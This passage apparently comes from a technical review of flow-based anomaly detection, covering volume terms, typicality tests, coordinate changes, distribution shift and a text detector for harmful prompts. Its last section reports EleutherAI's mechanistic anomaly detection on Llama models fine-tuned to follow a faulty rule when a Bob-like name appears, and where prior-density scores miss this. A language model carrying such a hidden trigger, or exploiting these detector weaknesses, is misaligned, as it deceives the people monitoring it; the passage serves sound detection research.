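In most of the defect detectors, the volume term varies from point to point. A flow can then give an anomaly a high density by stretching space strongly around it, even if its latent lies far from the origin. The opposite can also happen, with a latent close to the origin and a very negative volume term. Three invented activations show how the rankings can differ under a standard Gaussian prior, where the log density, apart from a constant, is the volume term minus half the squared length of the latent:

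| Activation | Length of latent | Volume term | Log density without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Anomaly A | 3 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Anomaly B | 0.5 | −4 | −4.1 |

A detector that uses the length of the latent vector catches anomaly A and misses B, while one that uses the full density does the reverse.

The published detectors differ in whether they include the volume term in the anomaly score. Rudolph and colleagues train DifferNet with the term but leave it out of the score. Gudovskiy and colleagues include it in both training and scoring. Yu and colleagues give the formula for the full density but describe the score as a sum of probabilities over channels, so the role of the volume term in their score is unclear.

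DifferNet and CFLOW-AD both work well, but their results are weak evidence about whether the volume term helps, because the methods also differ in their backbones and in whether they score locations or whole images. A better comparison would change only whether the score includes the volume term, or use a flow in which the scores with and without it always give the same ranking.

### Flows with a constant volume term

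Abu Zaid and colleagues recommend uniformly scaling flows, in which the absolute Jacobian determinant has the same value *κ* at every point. With a standard Gaussian prior, such a flow ranks activations by the length of their latents alone. The proof needs only the change-of-variables formula. Write *f* for the flow and subtract the log densities of two activations, *h* and *h*′. The term log *κ* appears in both and cancels, as does the constant of the Gaussian, which leaves

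$$\log p(h)-\log p(h')=\frac{\|f(h')\|^2-\|f(h)\|^2}{2}.$$

The left side is negative exactly when *f*(*h*) is longer than *f*(*h*′), so a lower density always means a longer latent, and vice versa. This holds for both normal and anomalous inputs, but the density here is the one the flow assigns. If the flow fits the data badly, the two scores still rank inputs in the same order, but both can be wrong.

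The easiest way to build such a flow is to use additive coupling layers. Abu Zaid and colleagues place each additive layer between a learned linear map and the inverse of that map. The linear map mixes the entries, and its inverse cancels its effect on volume. A final linear layer sets the overall value of *κ*.

Their main theoretical result connects these flows to Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), an older method that does not estimate a density. Deep SVDD trains an ordinary network to map normal inputs close to a fixed centre *c*, in effect fitting a small sphere around them. Its loss is the average squared distance from *c* plus a penalty on large weights, and an input's distance from *c* is its anomaly score.

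To get nearly the same loss from a uniformly scaling flow, choose a Gaussian prior with mean *c* and variance ½ in every direction. Its log density is a constant minus ‖*z* − *c*‖². Apart from that constant, maximum-likelihood training then minimises

$$\text{average of } \|f(h)-c\|^2-\log\kappa.$$

The first part is the same as in Deep SVDD, and −log *κ* replaces the penalty on weights. A Deep SVDD network can reduce the distances to zero by mapping every input to *c*, but it then cannot distinguish defects from normal inputs. Designers usually prevent this by restricting the network, for example by leaving out its bias terms. In a flow, −log *κ* already penalises such contraction.

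Deep SVDD can also rank inputs wrongly without collapsing. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian in *d* dimensions, with *d* greater than 2. Abu Zaid and colleagues consider a map that sends a point at distance *r* from the origin to distance 1/(*αr*) from the centre. The average squared distance from the centre is then 1/(*α*²(*d* − 2)), which approaches zero as *α* grows, but the rarest points, which had the largest *r*, now lie closest to the centre and look the most normal. A uniformly scaling flow cannot reach a perfect fit this way, because its density would also rank the points wrongly.

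### A test with a known density

The true density of real activations is unknown, so Abu Zaid and colleagues first tested the methods on a mixture of two Gaussians. One is centred at 1 in every entry and has variance 1 in every direction. The other is centred at −1 in every entry and has variance 5 in half of the directions and ½ in the rest. Because the second Gaussian fills a larger volume than the first, a flow should stretch space by different amounts around the two centres.

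They trained three models in 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions: Deep SVDD, a uniformly scaling flow, and an otherwise identical flow with affine coupling layers. For each, they chose the best of ten settings by validation loss. They then compared each point's true density with the length of its latent vector or, for Deep SVDD, its distance from the centre.

Only the uniformly scaling flow consistently gave less probable points longer latent vectors in up to 128 dimensions. For the affine flow, the relation between probability and latent length was already imperfect in two dimensions and broke down at 128. Deep SVDD showed no useful relation at any size.

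However, the two flows estimated the density about equally well, even at 128 dimensions. The affine flow had therefore learned the distribution, but recovering the ranking required the volume term as well as the latents. For an affine flow, this result favours scoring by the full density, at least on data like its training data. The test contained no anomalies, so it does not show whether the volume term helps as much with them.

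### Replacing the flow in defect detectors

Abu Zaid and colleagues then replaced the affine coupling layers in CFLOW-AD, FastFlow and U-Flow with additive ones. Additive layers are less flexible, so to compensate the team included learned linear maps with a fixed effect on volume. They trained each version three times per product, without product-specific tuning. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, and the average standard deviation between runs.

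| Detector and benchmark | Pictures, affine | Pictures, uniform | Pixels, affine | Pixels, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFLOW-AD, MVTec AD | 72.5 ± 12.8 | 90.8 ± 1.1 | 95.4 ± 1.0 | 96.6 ± 0.0 |
| FastFlow, MVTec AD | 91.3 ± 1.5 | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 95.8 ± 0.4 | 96.8 ± 0.2 |
| U-Flow, MVTec AD | 92.7 ± 4.6 | 94.5 ± 0.6 | 95.9 ± 2.8 | 97.0 ± 0.4 |
| CFLOW-AD, VisA | 82.5 ± 8.3 | 88.4 ± 0.9 | 97.8 ± 0.5 | 98.2 ± 0.0 |
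| FastFlow, VisA | 88.0 ± 1.7 | 87.7 ± 0.6 | 96.3 ± 0.7 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| U-Flow, VisA | 84.6 ± 6.7 | 85.6 ± 0.6 | 95.8 ± 3.8 | 95.7 ± 1.8 |

The uniformly scaling versions varied less between runs in every comparison. Their average accuracy rose in most cases and never fell by more than 0.3 points.

The averages don't show the large losses on some products. FastFlow fell from 96.5% to 84.9% on VisA's candles, from 91.8% to 71.0% on MVTec AD's cables and from 95.9% to 81.9% on its zippers. It did worse on 11 of the 15 MVTec AD products, but big gains on hazelnuts, screws and toothbrushes kept the average almost unchanged. CFLOW-AD fell from 97.7% to 72.1% on grids. Someone who inspects only one product may therefore get a very different result from the average.

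The 18-point gain for CFLOW-AD needs particular caution because the affine version scored only 72.5%, whereas Gudovskiy and colleagues had reported 98.3% for it. Their tuning of the image resolution is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Abu Zaid and colleagues also used half the original learning rate and stopped training after three epochs without improvement, whereas the original flow trained for 100 epochs. In the original experiments, the pixel AUROC varied by less than half a point between runs, and usually by less than a tenth. Affine layers can therefore train reliably in this detector, and much of the gain may come from avoiding failures that other training settings would also have prevented.

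Still, not all the failures were random. On tiles, the affine CFLOW-AD scored 40.3 ± 8.5%, so it tended to rate faulty tiles as more normal than faultless ones. A volume term that takes extreme values at a few locations in normal pictures could cause this, especially if a picture's score depends on its most anomalous location. That would also fit the much better pixel results. But a poorly trained flow might produce the same pattern for other reasons.

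### What the replacement changed

Replacing the coupling layers removes the varying volume term from the score, but it also changes how the flow trains and which distributions it can represent. The experiment measures the combined effect of these three changes. If a detector already scores images by the length of the latent vector, as DifferNet does, the replacement can help only through its effect on training.

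A further experiment on MVTec AD separated the effect of the coupling layers from that of the added linear maps. With additive layers alone, the image AUROC rose by 18.2 points for CFLOW-AD and 2.1 for U-Flow, so the linear maps were not responsible for those gains. FastFlow lost 7.1 points with additive layers alone but only 0.3 when the linear maps were added, which suggests that it needed the flexibility that additive layers lack. The experiment did not include affine layers with the linear maps, which had proved too unstable to train together, so it cannot show whether the maps also help a flow whose volume term varies.

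The pattern across detectors suggests that stability explains much of the gain. On whole images, CFLOW-AD, the least stable detector, gained the most, while FastFlow, the most stable, gained nothing. But FastFlow's pixel AUROC rose by 1.0 point on MVTec AD and 2.5 on VisA, even though its affine version had varied little between runs. Something besides avoiding failed runs must have helped, and the experiment does not identify it.

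A more direct test of the volume term would train one affine flow and score the same activations with and without it. Järve and colleagues' results for classifier activations allow this comparison, and neither score was always better. Abu Zaid and colleagues do not report this comparison for the defect detectors.

For a factory, the smaller variation between runs may matter more than the average accuracy, because an engineer who trains one flow per product and has no defective examples cannot measure the flow's AUROC and might not notice a failed training run.

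## Why can an exact density still rank anomalies as normal?

A score based on the flow's full density, including the volume term, can rank anomalies as normal even if the density is fitted perfectly. In high dimensions, normal inputs almost never produce the points of highest density. Changing coordinates can also change which of two points has the higher density. In practice, flows are also trained on a finite set of activations, which provide little information about what the density should be elsewhere.

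### Where the samples of a Gaussian lie

Nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the width of an activation in Llama 3.1 8B, have lengths between 62 and 66. The squared length of a sample is the sum of 4,096 squared entries that average 1 each, so it is about 4,096, and the length is about 64.

The log density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the origin, so it is about 2,048 higher at the origin than at a typical sample. A detector that flags low densities therefore rates the origin as the most normal point, even though samples almost never fall near it.

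The discrepancy arises because a thin shell of radius *r* has a volume proportional to *r*<sup>4,095</sup>. Moving from radius 64 to radius 32 raises the log density by 1,536 but lowers the log of the shell's volume by about 2,838, so the inner shell is far less probable despite its much higher density. The region that contains nearly all samples is called the typical set, and for this Gaussian it is a thin shell around the origin.

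If the flow only whitens the activations, it maps an input near the origin when the input's activation is close to the training average in every entry. Normal activations deviate from the average in thousands of small ways, so an input without those deviations is very unusual.

### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging densities that are too high as well as too low. Let *H* be the entropy, which is the average negative log density of samples from the model. A single point *x* is typical if

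$$|-\log p(x) - H| \le \varepsilon.$$

For a standard Gaussian in *d* dimensions, the left side equals half the difference between *d* and the squared length of *x*, so the condition describes a shell of radius √*d*. The test works on batches of *M* inputs:

1. Estimate *H* by averaging the negative log density over the training data.
2. Draw many random batches of size *M* from held-out normal data, and record how far each batch's average lies from *H*.
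3. Set the threshold *ε* at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Flag a new batch if its average lies further from *H* than *ε*.

The test, using a Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, flagged every batch of ten house-number pictures and about 1% of batches of ten CIFAR-10 pictures. It flagged only 42% of batches of two house-number pictures.

Larger batches help because averaging shrinks random variation. Suppose the log densities of normal inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and those of anomalies are higher by 1 on average. A single anomaly is hard to notice, but the average log density of 25 normal inputs has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a batch of 25 anomalies stands out by five standard deviations. But as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, inputs in practice rarely arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely anomalous.

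Testing inputs in batches doesn't help when the anomalies have the same average log density as normal inputs. For a flow trained on CelebA portraits, the log densities of CIFAR pictures peaked at nearly the same value as those of the portraits. The average for the CIFAR pictures was even closer to *H* than the average for new portraits, so no threshold could have separated the CIFAR pictures from the portraits.

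Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, scored individual images with a residual flow on pixels. The table gives AUROC values, in percent, for the full density and two typicality scores. One score measures how far the log of the full density is from its typical value, and the other measures how far the latent's length is from √*d*.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Full density | Typicality, full density | Typicality, latent length |
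|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6 | 88.7 | 93.4 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.6 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5 | 36.3 | 37.8 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 88.0 | 77.0 | 20.7 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 97.9 | 96.9 | 0.6 |

Testing for typicality improves detection when anomalies have too high a density, and worsens it in the other cases. An AUROC of 36% means that the portraits usually had more typical densities than the CIFAR-10 pictures. The 0.6% in the last row is stranger, because the latents of clothing lay closer to the expected radius than those of the digits the flow was trained on. This flow had therefore not mapped its own normal data to the prior.

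Nalisnick and colleagues also tested latent length on batches. With the CIFAR-10 flow and batches of 25, latent length flagged 35% of the house-number batches, while a typicality test on the full density flagged all of them. They suggest that the volume term supplied the information that latent length lacked. But latent length did better on pairs of ImageNet pictures, detecting 87% against 64% for the full density.

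### Several models instead of one

A typicality test can also fail because the learned distribution has a larger typical set than the true one. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, showed this using a mixture of 20 well-separated Gaussians in 100 dimensions as the true distribution. They fitted five models of the same form from different random starting points. Each model used only about 12 of its 20 components, so some had to cover the empty space between several true clusters.

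Nearly all true samples were typical under every learned model, so the fit looked good when judged only on normal data. But only about 40% of each model's own samples were typical under the true distribution. A detector based on one of these models would therefore accept points that are atypical under the true distribution.

Laine and Tomlin therefore flag an input if it is atypical under any member of the ensemble. This works when the models err in different places. Theirs did, since most samples from one model were atypical under the others. Flows with the same architecture may make the same errors, and in the pixel experiments described earlier, averaging five flows did not help. The rule also raises the false alarm rate. If each of five members wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, independently of the others, the ensemble wrongly flags about 23%.

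### Is the density right or wrong?

The typicality argument assumes that anomalies may lie in regions where the distribution of normal data has high density but little total probability. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, find this implausible for the standard image sets. We would not expect to see a house number however many images we drew from the CIFAR-10 distribution. House numbers should therefore have zero density under that distribution, and a flow that assigns them a high density has estimated it wrongly.

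They correctly add that no detector can be perfect if the two distributions overlap. However, the unavoidable error can be negligible. In the Gaussian example, a detector that flags every latent shorter than 32 would almost never flag a normal sample, although a normal sample's latent could in principle be that short.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalised typicality test works well on the usual image benchmarks, and concludes that a failed density test does not prove that the model is badly fitted. These experiments can't show whether the model is badly fitted, because the true density of images is unknown. A typicality test can succeed in either case, since it can catch outliers with unusually high density whether that density is correct or the result of estimation error.

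Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove a limit that applies whichever side is right. Under a mild condition, any score that reduces an input to one number has some distribution of anomalies that it detects no better than chance. For example, if the latents of all anomalies lie along a single axis, at the same distances from the origin as normal latents, their prior densities have the same distribution as those of normal inputs. Testing for low or atypical density then can't detect the anomalies, although the pattern is obvious in the latents themselves.

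### Changing the coordinates

Typicality tests assume that the value of the log density is meaningful. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) challenge this assumption in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They argue that whether an input is anomalous shouldn't depend on how it is represented. A detector with a perfect density model should therefore give the same answer after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, but such a change can alter the density values.

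The simplest case has one dimension. Let *F*(*h*) be the cumulative distribution function, the probability that a normal activation is at most *h*. Its derivative is the density *p*(*h*). If *u* = *F*(*h*) is the new coordinate, the change-of-variables formula gives

$$p_U(u) = \frac{p(h)}{F'(h)} = \frac{p(h)}{p(h)} = 1.$$

Every point now has density 1, even though *u* contains the same information as *h*. The log density is therefore zero everywhere and the entropy is zero, so every point also passes the typicality test.

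Suppose, for example, that an activation *h* lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2*h*, so larger values have higher density. Its cumulative distribution function is *F*(*h*) = *h*², so squaring the activation makes the density uniform. Cubing it instead reverses the ranking, giving larger values lower density.

| Coordinate | Density at *h* = 0.1 | Density at *h* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.2 | 1.8 |
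| *h*² | 1 | 1 |
| *h*³ | 6.67 | 0.74 |

In more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh show that one can impose almost any ranking by changing a single entry of each point. The desired density at each point, *s*, must be continuous and stay above some positive minimum. The map keeps every entry except the last, which it replaces with the integral of *p*/*s* along that entry. Its volume factor is *p*/*s*, and dividing the original density *p* by this factor gives *s*.

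Fixing the distribution of the new coordinates doesn't remove this freedom. For any two points in two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous, invertible map that swaps their densities without changing the overall distribution. The map makes the distribution uniform, twists a small region so that the two points swap places, then reverses the first step. For example, it can move a point near the centre of a standard Gaussian far from the centre, while the distribution remains a standard Gaussian.

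Two perfect flows fitted to the same activations give each activation the same full density, which is the true density in the backbone's coordinates, but they can map it to different places in the prior. Adding the twist to a perfect flow changes this mapping without affecting the training loss. If a detector uses the prior density, an activation's score therefore depends partly on which of many equally good maps training found.

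### Are a backbone's coordinates a reasonable choice?

The full density still depends on the backbone's coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh make no exception for learned features. Their argument applies even if each entry of an activation describes one meaningful property, because stretching each property separately can still change the density.

Invertible linear changes of coordinates, such as standardising or whitening, do not change the ranking, however, so the backbone's coordinates only need to be reasonable up to such a map. There is some reason to think that those of a classifier's penultimate layer are, because the next step computes the logits as weighted sums of the layer's entries, so equal steps in a given direction change the logits by equal amounts. Cubing the entries would destroy this property, and the classifier would need a different last layer.

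The backbone's coordinates suit classification, but not necessarily detection. A threshold on the density is the best possible detection rule if anomalies are spread evenly over the space. For that to hold in the backbone's coordinates, unfamiliar inputs must land in the gaps between normal activations about as often as an even spread would predict. The backbone's training does not guarantee this.

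The choice of coordinates has practical consequences, as shown by the scaling discussed earlier, which divides an activation of length *r* by *r*<sup>*β*</sup>. For *β* between 0 and 1, this is an invertible, nonlinear change of coordinates that adds *βd* log *r*, plus a constant, to the log density. For a 512-number activation and *β* = 0.5, an activation that is 10% longer than another gains about 24 in log density relative to it. Even a perfect flow would therefore rank short activations as more anomalous after the scaling than before. This may partly explain why scaling helps when unfamiliar pictures produce short activations, in addition to the better fit it gives a Gaussian model.

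The ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If *p* is the density of normal activations and *b* is the density of a broader background distribution, a change of coordinates divides both by the same volume factor, which cancels in *p*/*b*. In the example above, with a background that is uniform in *h*, the ratio is 0.2 at *h* = 0.1 and 1.8 at *h* = 0.9 in all three coordinates.

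The difficulty is then choosing the background. If *b* is the true distribution of anomalies, the ratio is the best possible score, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath note that a wrong density model that happened to resemble this ratio would beat a perfect model of the normal data. With a badly chosen background, the ratio can be worse than the plain density, which is itself a ratio with a uniform background in the chosen coordinates. Ratios therefore still assume something about anomalies, but they make the assumption explicit, and an engineer can judge a collection of background pictures more easily than a coordinate system.

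### What finite training data leave open

So far the density has been exact. A real flow sees a finite number of activations, and its training loss depends only on the densities at those points. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that any model with bounded density has a rival with the same training loss that gives an arbitrarily high density to any finite set of chosen outsiders. The proof builds the rival:

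1. Draw a small ball around each training point. Because the density is bounded, the total probability inside the balls shrinks to zero with their volume, so one can make it at most one half.
2. Keep the original density inside these balls and remove it everywhere else. This frees at least half of the probability.
3. Draw balls with a total volume of 1/(2*c*) around the outsiders, and spread the freed probability evenly over them. The density there is at least ½ divided by 1/(2*c*), which is *c*.

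The rival has the same density as the original at every training point, and *c* can be as large as one likes.

A validation set would expose this rival, because it gives zero density to new normal inputs outside the balls. To build a rival that a validation set would not expose, we can multiply the original density by 0.99 everywhere and spread the remaining 1% of the probability over tiny balls around the outsiders. The log density of every normal input, old or new, falls by only 0.01, while the outsiders can still have any density. If we give them the typical density of normal inputs, a typicality test would not flag them either.

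The proposition shows only that such models exist. Coupling layers are smooth functions with shared weights, and nothing suggests that training would place isolated spikes on arbitrary activations. Flows have failed on pixels but almost never on the tabular data of Kim and colleagues, which suggests that their behaviour away from the training data depends on the architecture and the kind of data.

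Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, propose that flows trained on images produce something like these spikes, along surfaces rather than at points. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The normal component has standard deviations *σ*, *σ* and *ε*, so it resembles a thin sheet. The outlying component has standard deviations *ε*, *σ* and *ε*, so it resembles a thread, and it receives a small share *δ* of the probability.

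With *σ* = 1, *ε* = 0.0001 and *δ* = 0.001, the density at the centre of the thread is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread. Simple pictures resemble the thread because they vary in fewer ways than complex ones. This would explain why flows trained on complex pictures assign high densities to simple ones, but flows trained on simple pictures don't assign high densities to complex ones. It would also explain why flows trained on complex pictures never generate the simple ones.

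Kamkari and colleagues base a remedy on this explanation. They use only the trained model to estimate the number of directions in which its distribution extends around an input. They accept the input as normal only if both its density and this number are high. On images, this method performed as well as or better than other detectors that used the same generative models.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar pictures

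Kim and Yoon's correction starts from entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads. Let *P* be the distribution of normal inputs, *Q* that of the anomalies and *p*<sub>θ</sub> the flow's density. The difference in average log density between normal inputs and anomalies is

$$D(Q\|p_\theta) - D(P\|p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P),$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the flow fits perfectly, the second term vanishes. The difference can still be negative when the anomalies have much lower entropy than the normal inputs. Adding noise to the anomalies raises their entropy and should lower their density, but a detector does not know which inputs to alter.

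Kim and Yoon use activations to decide. They record the activations of normal pictures in a fixed ResNet-152, then find the highest cosine similarity *λ* between a new picture's activation and the stored ones. They add Gaussian noise to the picture's pixels with a standard deviation proportional to 1 − *λ*, and score the noisy picture by the flow's density. The method thus uses a flow on raw pixels, with activations only setting the amount of noise. These are some of the AUROC values, in percent:

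| Normal data | Anomalies | Flow alone | Picture plus noise | Noise without picture | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 2.8 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 88.0 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.5 |

The improvement over the flow alone is very large, but the last two columns undermine the case for using the flow. Similarity alone did at least as well as the full method on nine of the ten pairs tested. The full method also worked just as well when the flow received only the noise, without the picture. In that version, the flow does little more than measure the amount of noise, which is set by the similarity score.

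To test whether the flow adds anything, Kim and Yoon replaced *λ* with random numbers that separated normal inputs from anomalies with an AUROC of 76%. For a flow trained on house numbers, the combined score had an AUROC of 78% to 82%, so the flow did contribute. But the same kind of flow without noise scored above 99% on those pairs, so the noise had destroyed most of the signal.

### Testing a window of latents

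Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026), in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, fit a flow to raw time series, such as sensor readings. They then test whether a whole window of latents follows the expected distribution, instead of scoring individual densities.

The flow maps each observation to a latent, given the observations just before it. Training constrains the mean of the latents at each step to be a matrix times the previous mean plus a constant vector. Subtracting the predicted mean should leave independent samples from a standard Gaussian. A multivariate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the latents in a window and that of the Gaussian. The detector raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a critical value that depends on the window's length.

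Such a test detects a run of latents near the origin, because samples from a standard Gaussian would be more spread out. Given enough latents, it would also detect that they all lie along one axis. The choice of coordinates matters less too. If an invertible flow maps the distribution of normal inputs exactly to the prior, it maps every other input distribution to something different, so a long enough window can in principle reveal any change in distribution.

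The same test also checks whether training worked. If the latents of the training series fail it, the flow has not learned the prescribed distribution and the detector isn't ready for use. On synthetic series, Baumgartner and colleagues detected changes in frequency, amplitude and noise. On real data, the method performed about as well as established ones, so its advantages are mainly that it provides a way of checking training and doesn't need anomalies to tune a threshold.

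Applying the test to a backbone's activations would require windows of related inputs, such as successive video frames. The test would also have the same limits as the batch tests described earlier. The next section covers refitting after a shift, which is a separate problem.

### Typicality for text

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of typicality to harmful prompts for language models. Its detector, T3, learns only from harmless texts, about 40,000 of them, and flags texts that differ from them. It works on text embeddings, the output activations of networks trained to represent a whole text as one vector. It does not use a flow.

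The embeddings do form a shell. For 10,000 harmless texts, each embedded as 1,024 numbers, the distances from the mean closely followed the distribution expected of a Gaussian. But the direction in which a text deviated from the mean mattered more than how far it deviated. Distance alone separated these texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of only 73.3%, while the Mahalanobis distance, which also takes direction into account, reached 94.4%.

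T3 measures how a text's neighbourhood overlaps with those of the reference texts, rather than using either distance. It computes four measures of this overlap for each of three embedding networks, giving 12 numbers per text. One measure, for example, counts the reference texts that have the new text among their near neighbours. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, then models the 12 numbers. The detector can therefore flag a text for having unusually many neighbours as well as unusually few, so it tests for typicality without estimating a density in 1,024 dimensions.

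At thresholds that caught 95% of the harmful texts, the support vector version wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless texts on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of abusive posts. The best competing methods wrongly flagged 75.2% and 61.7%.

These figures probably overstate how well T3 detects harm. The harmful texts came from the benchmarks, but the harmless ones came from held-out parts of the instruction collections T3 trained on. OffensEval and Davidson consist of tweets, so a detector could score well just by distinguishing tweets from instructions. A fairer test uses harmless prompts that look harmful. Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer false refusals than with traditional methods on one such benchmark, OR-Bench. Two of the four quantities also depend on distances between the texts being tested, so a prompt's score can change with the other prompts in its batch.

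## Why does the prior density fail when the activation distribution shifts?

Training fits the prior only to the latents of the flow's training activations. Fine-tuning the backbone or sending it a new kind of prompt can move every activation, and the latents of ordinary inputs can then leave the region where the prior density is high. When this happens, a detector that scores by the prior density mostly measures the shift. It raises false alarms and can rank anomalies as more normal than ordinary inputs, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

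Detectors without a flow have the same weakness. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, found that image detectors gave high anomaly scores to ordinary pictures with a new background or style. Some anomalies scored low because their background or style resembled that of the training pictures. *TTTFlow* (2022) uses this sensitivity to measure how far new data have shifted, by fitting a flow to a classifier's feature maps.

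### How a shift changes the ranking

Suppose that ordinary latents used to follow a standard Gaussian and that a shift has moved them all by a vector *m*. Anomalies have moved by *m* as well, plus a further vector *a* that makes them anomalous. With a Gaussian prior, ranking by prior density is the same as ranking by squared length. On average, an anomaly's squared length exceeds that of an ordinary latent by

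$$\|m+a\|^2-\|m\|^2=\|a\|^2+2\,m\cdot a.$$

Without a shift, only ‖*a*‖² remains, and it is always positive. With a shift, the term 2*m*·*a* is negative if the anomaly points back towards the origin, and it outweighs ‖*a*‖² if the shift is large enough.

A shift makes an anomaly harder to detect even if *a* is at right angles to *m*. An ordinary latent can be written as *m* + *ε*, where *ε* is random, with variance 1 in every direction. The latent's squared length contains the term 2*m*·*ε*, which has a standard deviation of 2‖*m*‖. As the shift grows, this variation becomes large enough to hide the anomaly's contribution.

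The table shows both effects in two dimensions, with unit variance around each centre. The last column replaces the origin with the new mean of the ordinary latents.

| Centre of ordinary latents | Centre of anomalies | AUROC, prior density | AUROC, distance from refitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 5% | 95% |
| (10, 0) | (10, 3) | 62% | 95% |

When the anomalies are centred at the origin, the chance that an anomaly's squared length exceeds *t* is exp(−*t*/2). Averaging this over ordinary latents centred at distance *δ* from the origin gives an AUROC of ½ exp(−*δ*²/4), which is 5.3% for *δ* = 3. Measuring length from the refitted mean instead puts the ordinary latents' centre at zero and the anomalies' centre at distance *δ*, so the AUROC becomes 94.7%.

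When the ordinary latents are centred at (10, 0), the squared length of the anomalies is still greater by 9 on average. But the random term has a standard deviation of 20 for each input and about 28 for the difference between two inputs. The average difference of 9 is only about a third of 28, which gives an AUROC of 62%.

In high dimensions, a shift that is small in every entry can be large overall. Moving each of 4,096 latent entries by 0.3 standard deviations raises the average squared length from 4,096 to about 4,465. Squared lengths had a standard deviation of about 91 before the shift, so a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary inputs then would flag about 99% of them afterwards.

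### Alice, Bob and a flow trained on another model

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, scored latents this way on language models that it had fine-tuned after training the flow. This is an example of mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to use a model's internals to recognise when the model produces an answer in an unusual way. EleutherAI described the flow experiment in a blog post, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) contains the full results.

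The models are "quirky" because their answers depend on a name in the prompt. If the prompt names Alice, the model should answer as accurately as it can. If it names Bob, the model should follow a faulty rule of thumb that is only sometimes right. The questions cover subjects such as arithmetic, the populations of cities and the sentiment of texts, with a separate model for each data set.

A detector could succeed by noticing the word "Alice", so the researchers used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The test then ran as follows:

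1. Collect trusted activations from the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names.
2. Fit a detector to these activations alone.
3. Score activations from the hardest quarter of the questions, using the other twelve names of each kind.
4. Compute the AUROC with Bob's prompts as the anomalies.

The flows came from earlier work. EleutherAI had trained them on layers 23 and 29 of the base Llama 3.1 8B, before any quirky fine-tuning, and reused them for convenience. Their prior is a Laplace distribution with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, so the log prior density is

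$$-\sqrt{2}\sum_i |z_i| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2.$$

The score depends on the sum of the absolute values of the latent's entries, not on its squared length. EleutherAI compared this score with the Mahalanobis distance of the same latents, taking the mean and covariance from the trusted data. The table gives the AUROC percentages that Johnston and colleagues report, with scores combined across layers.

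| Data set | Prior density of latents | Mahalanobis, latents | Mahalanobis, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 48.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Subtraction | 42.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Multiplication | 88.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Modular addition | 49.7 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Squaring | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Population | 47.2 | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| Sentiment | 56.5 | 55.3 | 54.1 |
| Natural language inference | 52.2 | 54.2 | 53.2 |
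| Hemisphere | 49.7 | 49.1 | 51.7 |
| Science questions | 45.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 73.7 | 74.1 |

On addition, subtraction and modular addition, the prior density distinguished Alice from Bob no better than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance separated the same latents almost perfectly. The flow had therefore preserved the difference between Alice and Bob, but the prior density did not reflect it. On squaring, the prior density separated them perfectly.

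On subtraction, the prior density gave opposite results at the two layers. Its AUROC was 90.6% at layer 23, but the average over both layers was 50.7%, which implies about 11% at layer 29. An AUROC that far below 50% means that Bob's latents usually had a higher prior density than Alice's, as in the example with anomalies at the origin.

The averages include three data sets on which the fine-tuned Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so no detector should be expected to find an anomaly: natural language inference, hemisphere and science questions. Without these data sets, the averages are 61.9% for the prior density, 85.6% for the Mahalanobis distance on latents and 85.7% for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

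The two Mahalanobis scores match very closely, but most of the data sets could hardly have revealed a difference. Both scores are at or near 100% on four of them and close to chance on another four. EleutherAI also found the match when it compared the scores on the same layers, whereas the raw scores in the table use other layers too.

### How far apart Alice and Bob were

The distance between the two groups of activations explains much of the variation between data sets. EleutherAI measured it as

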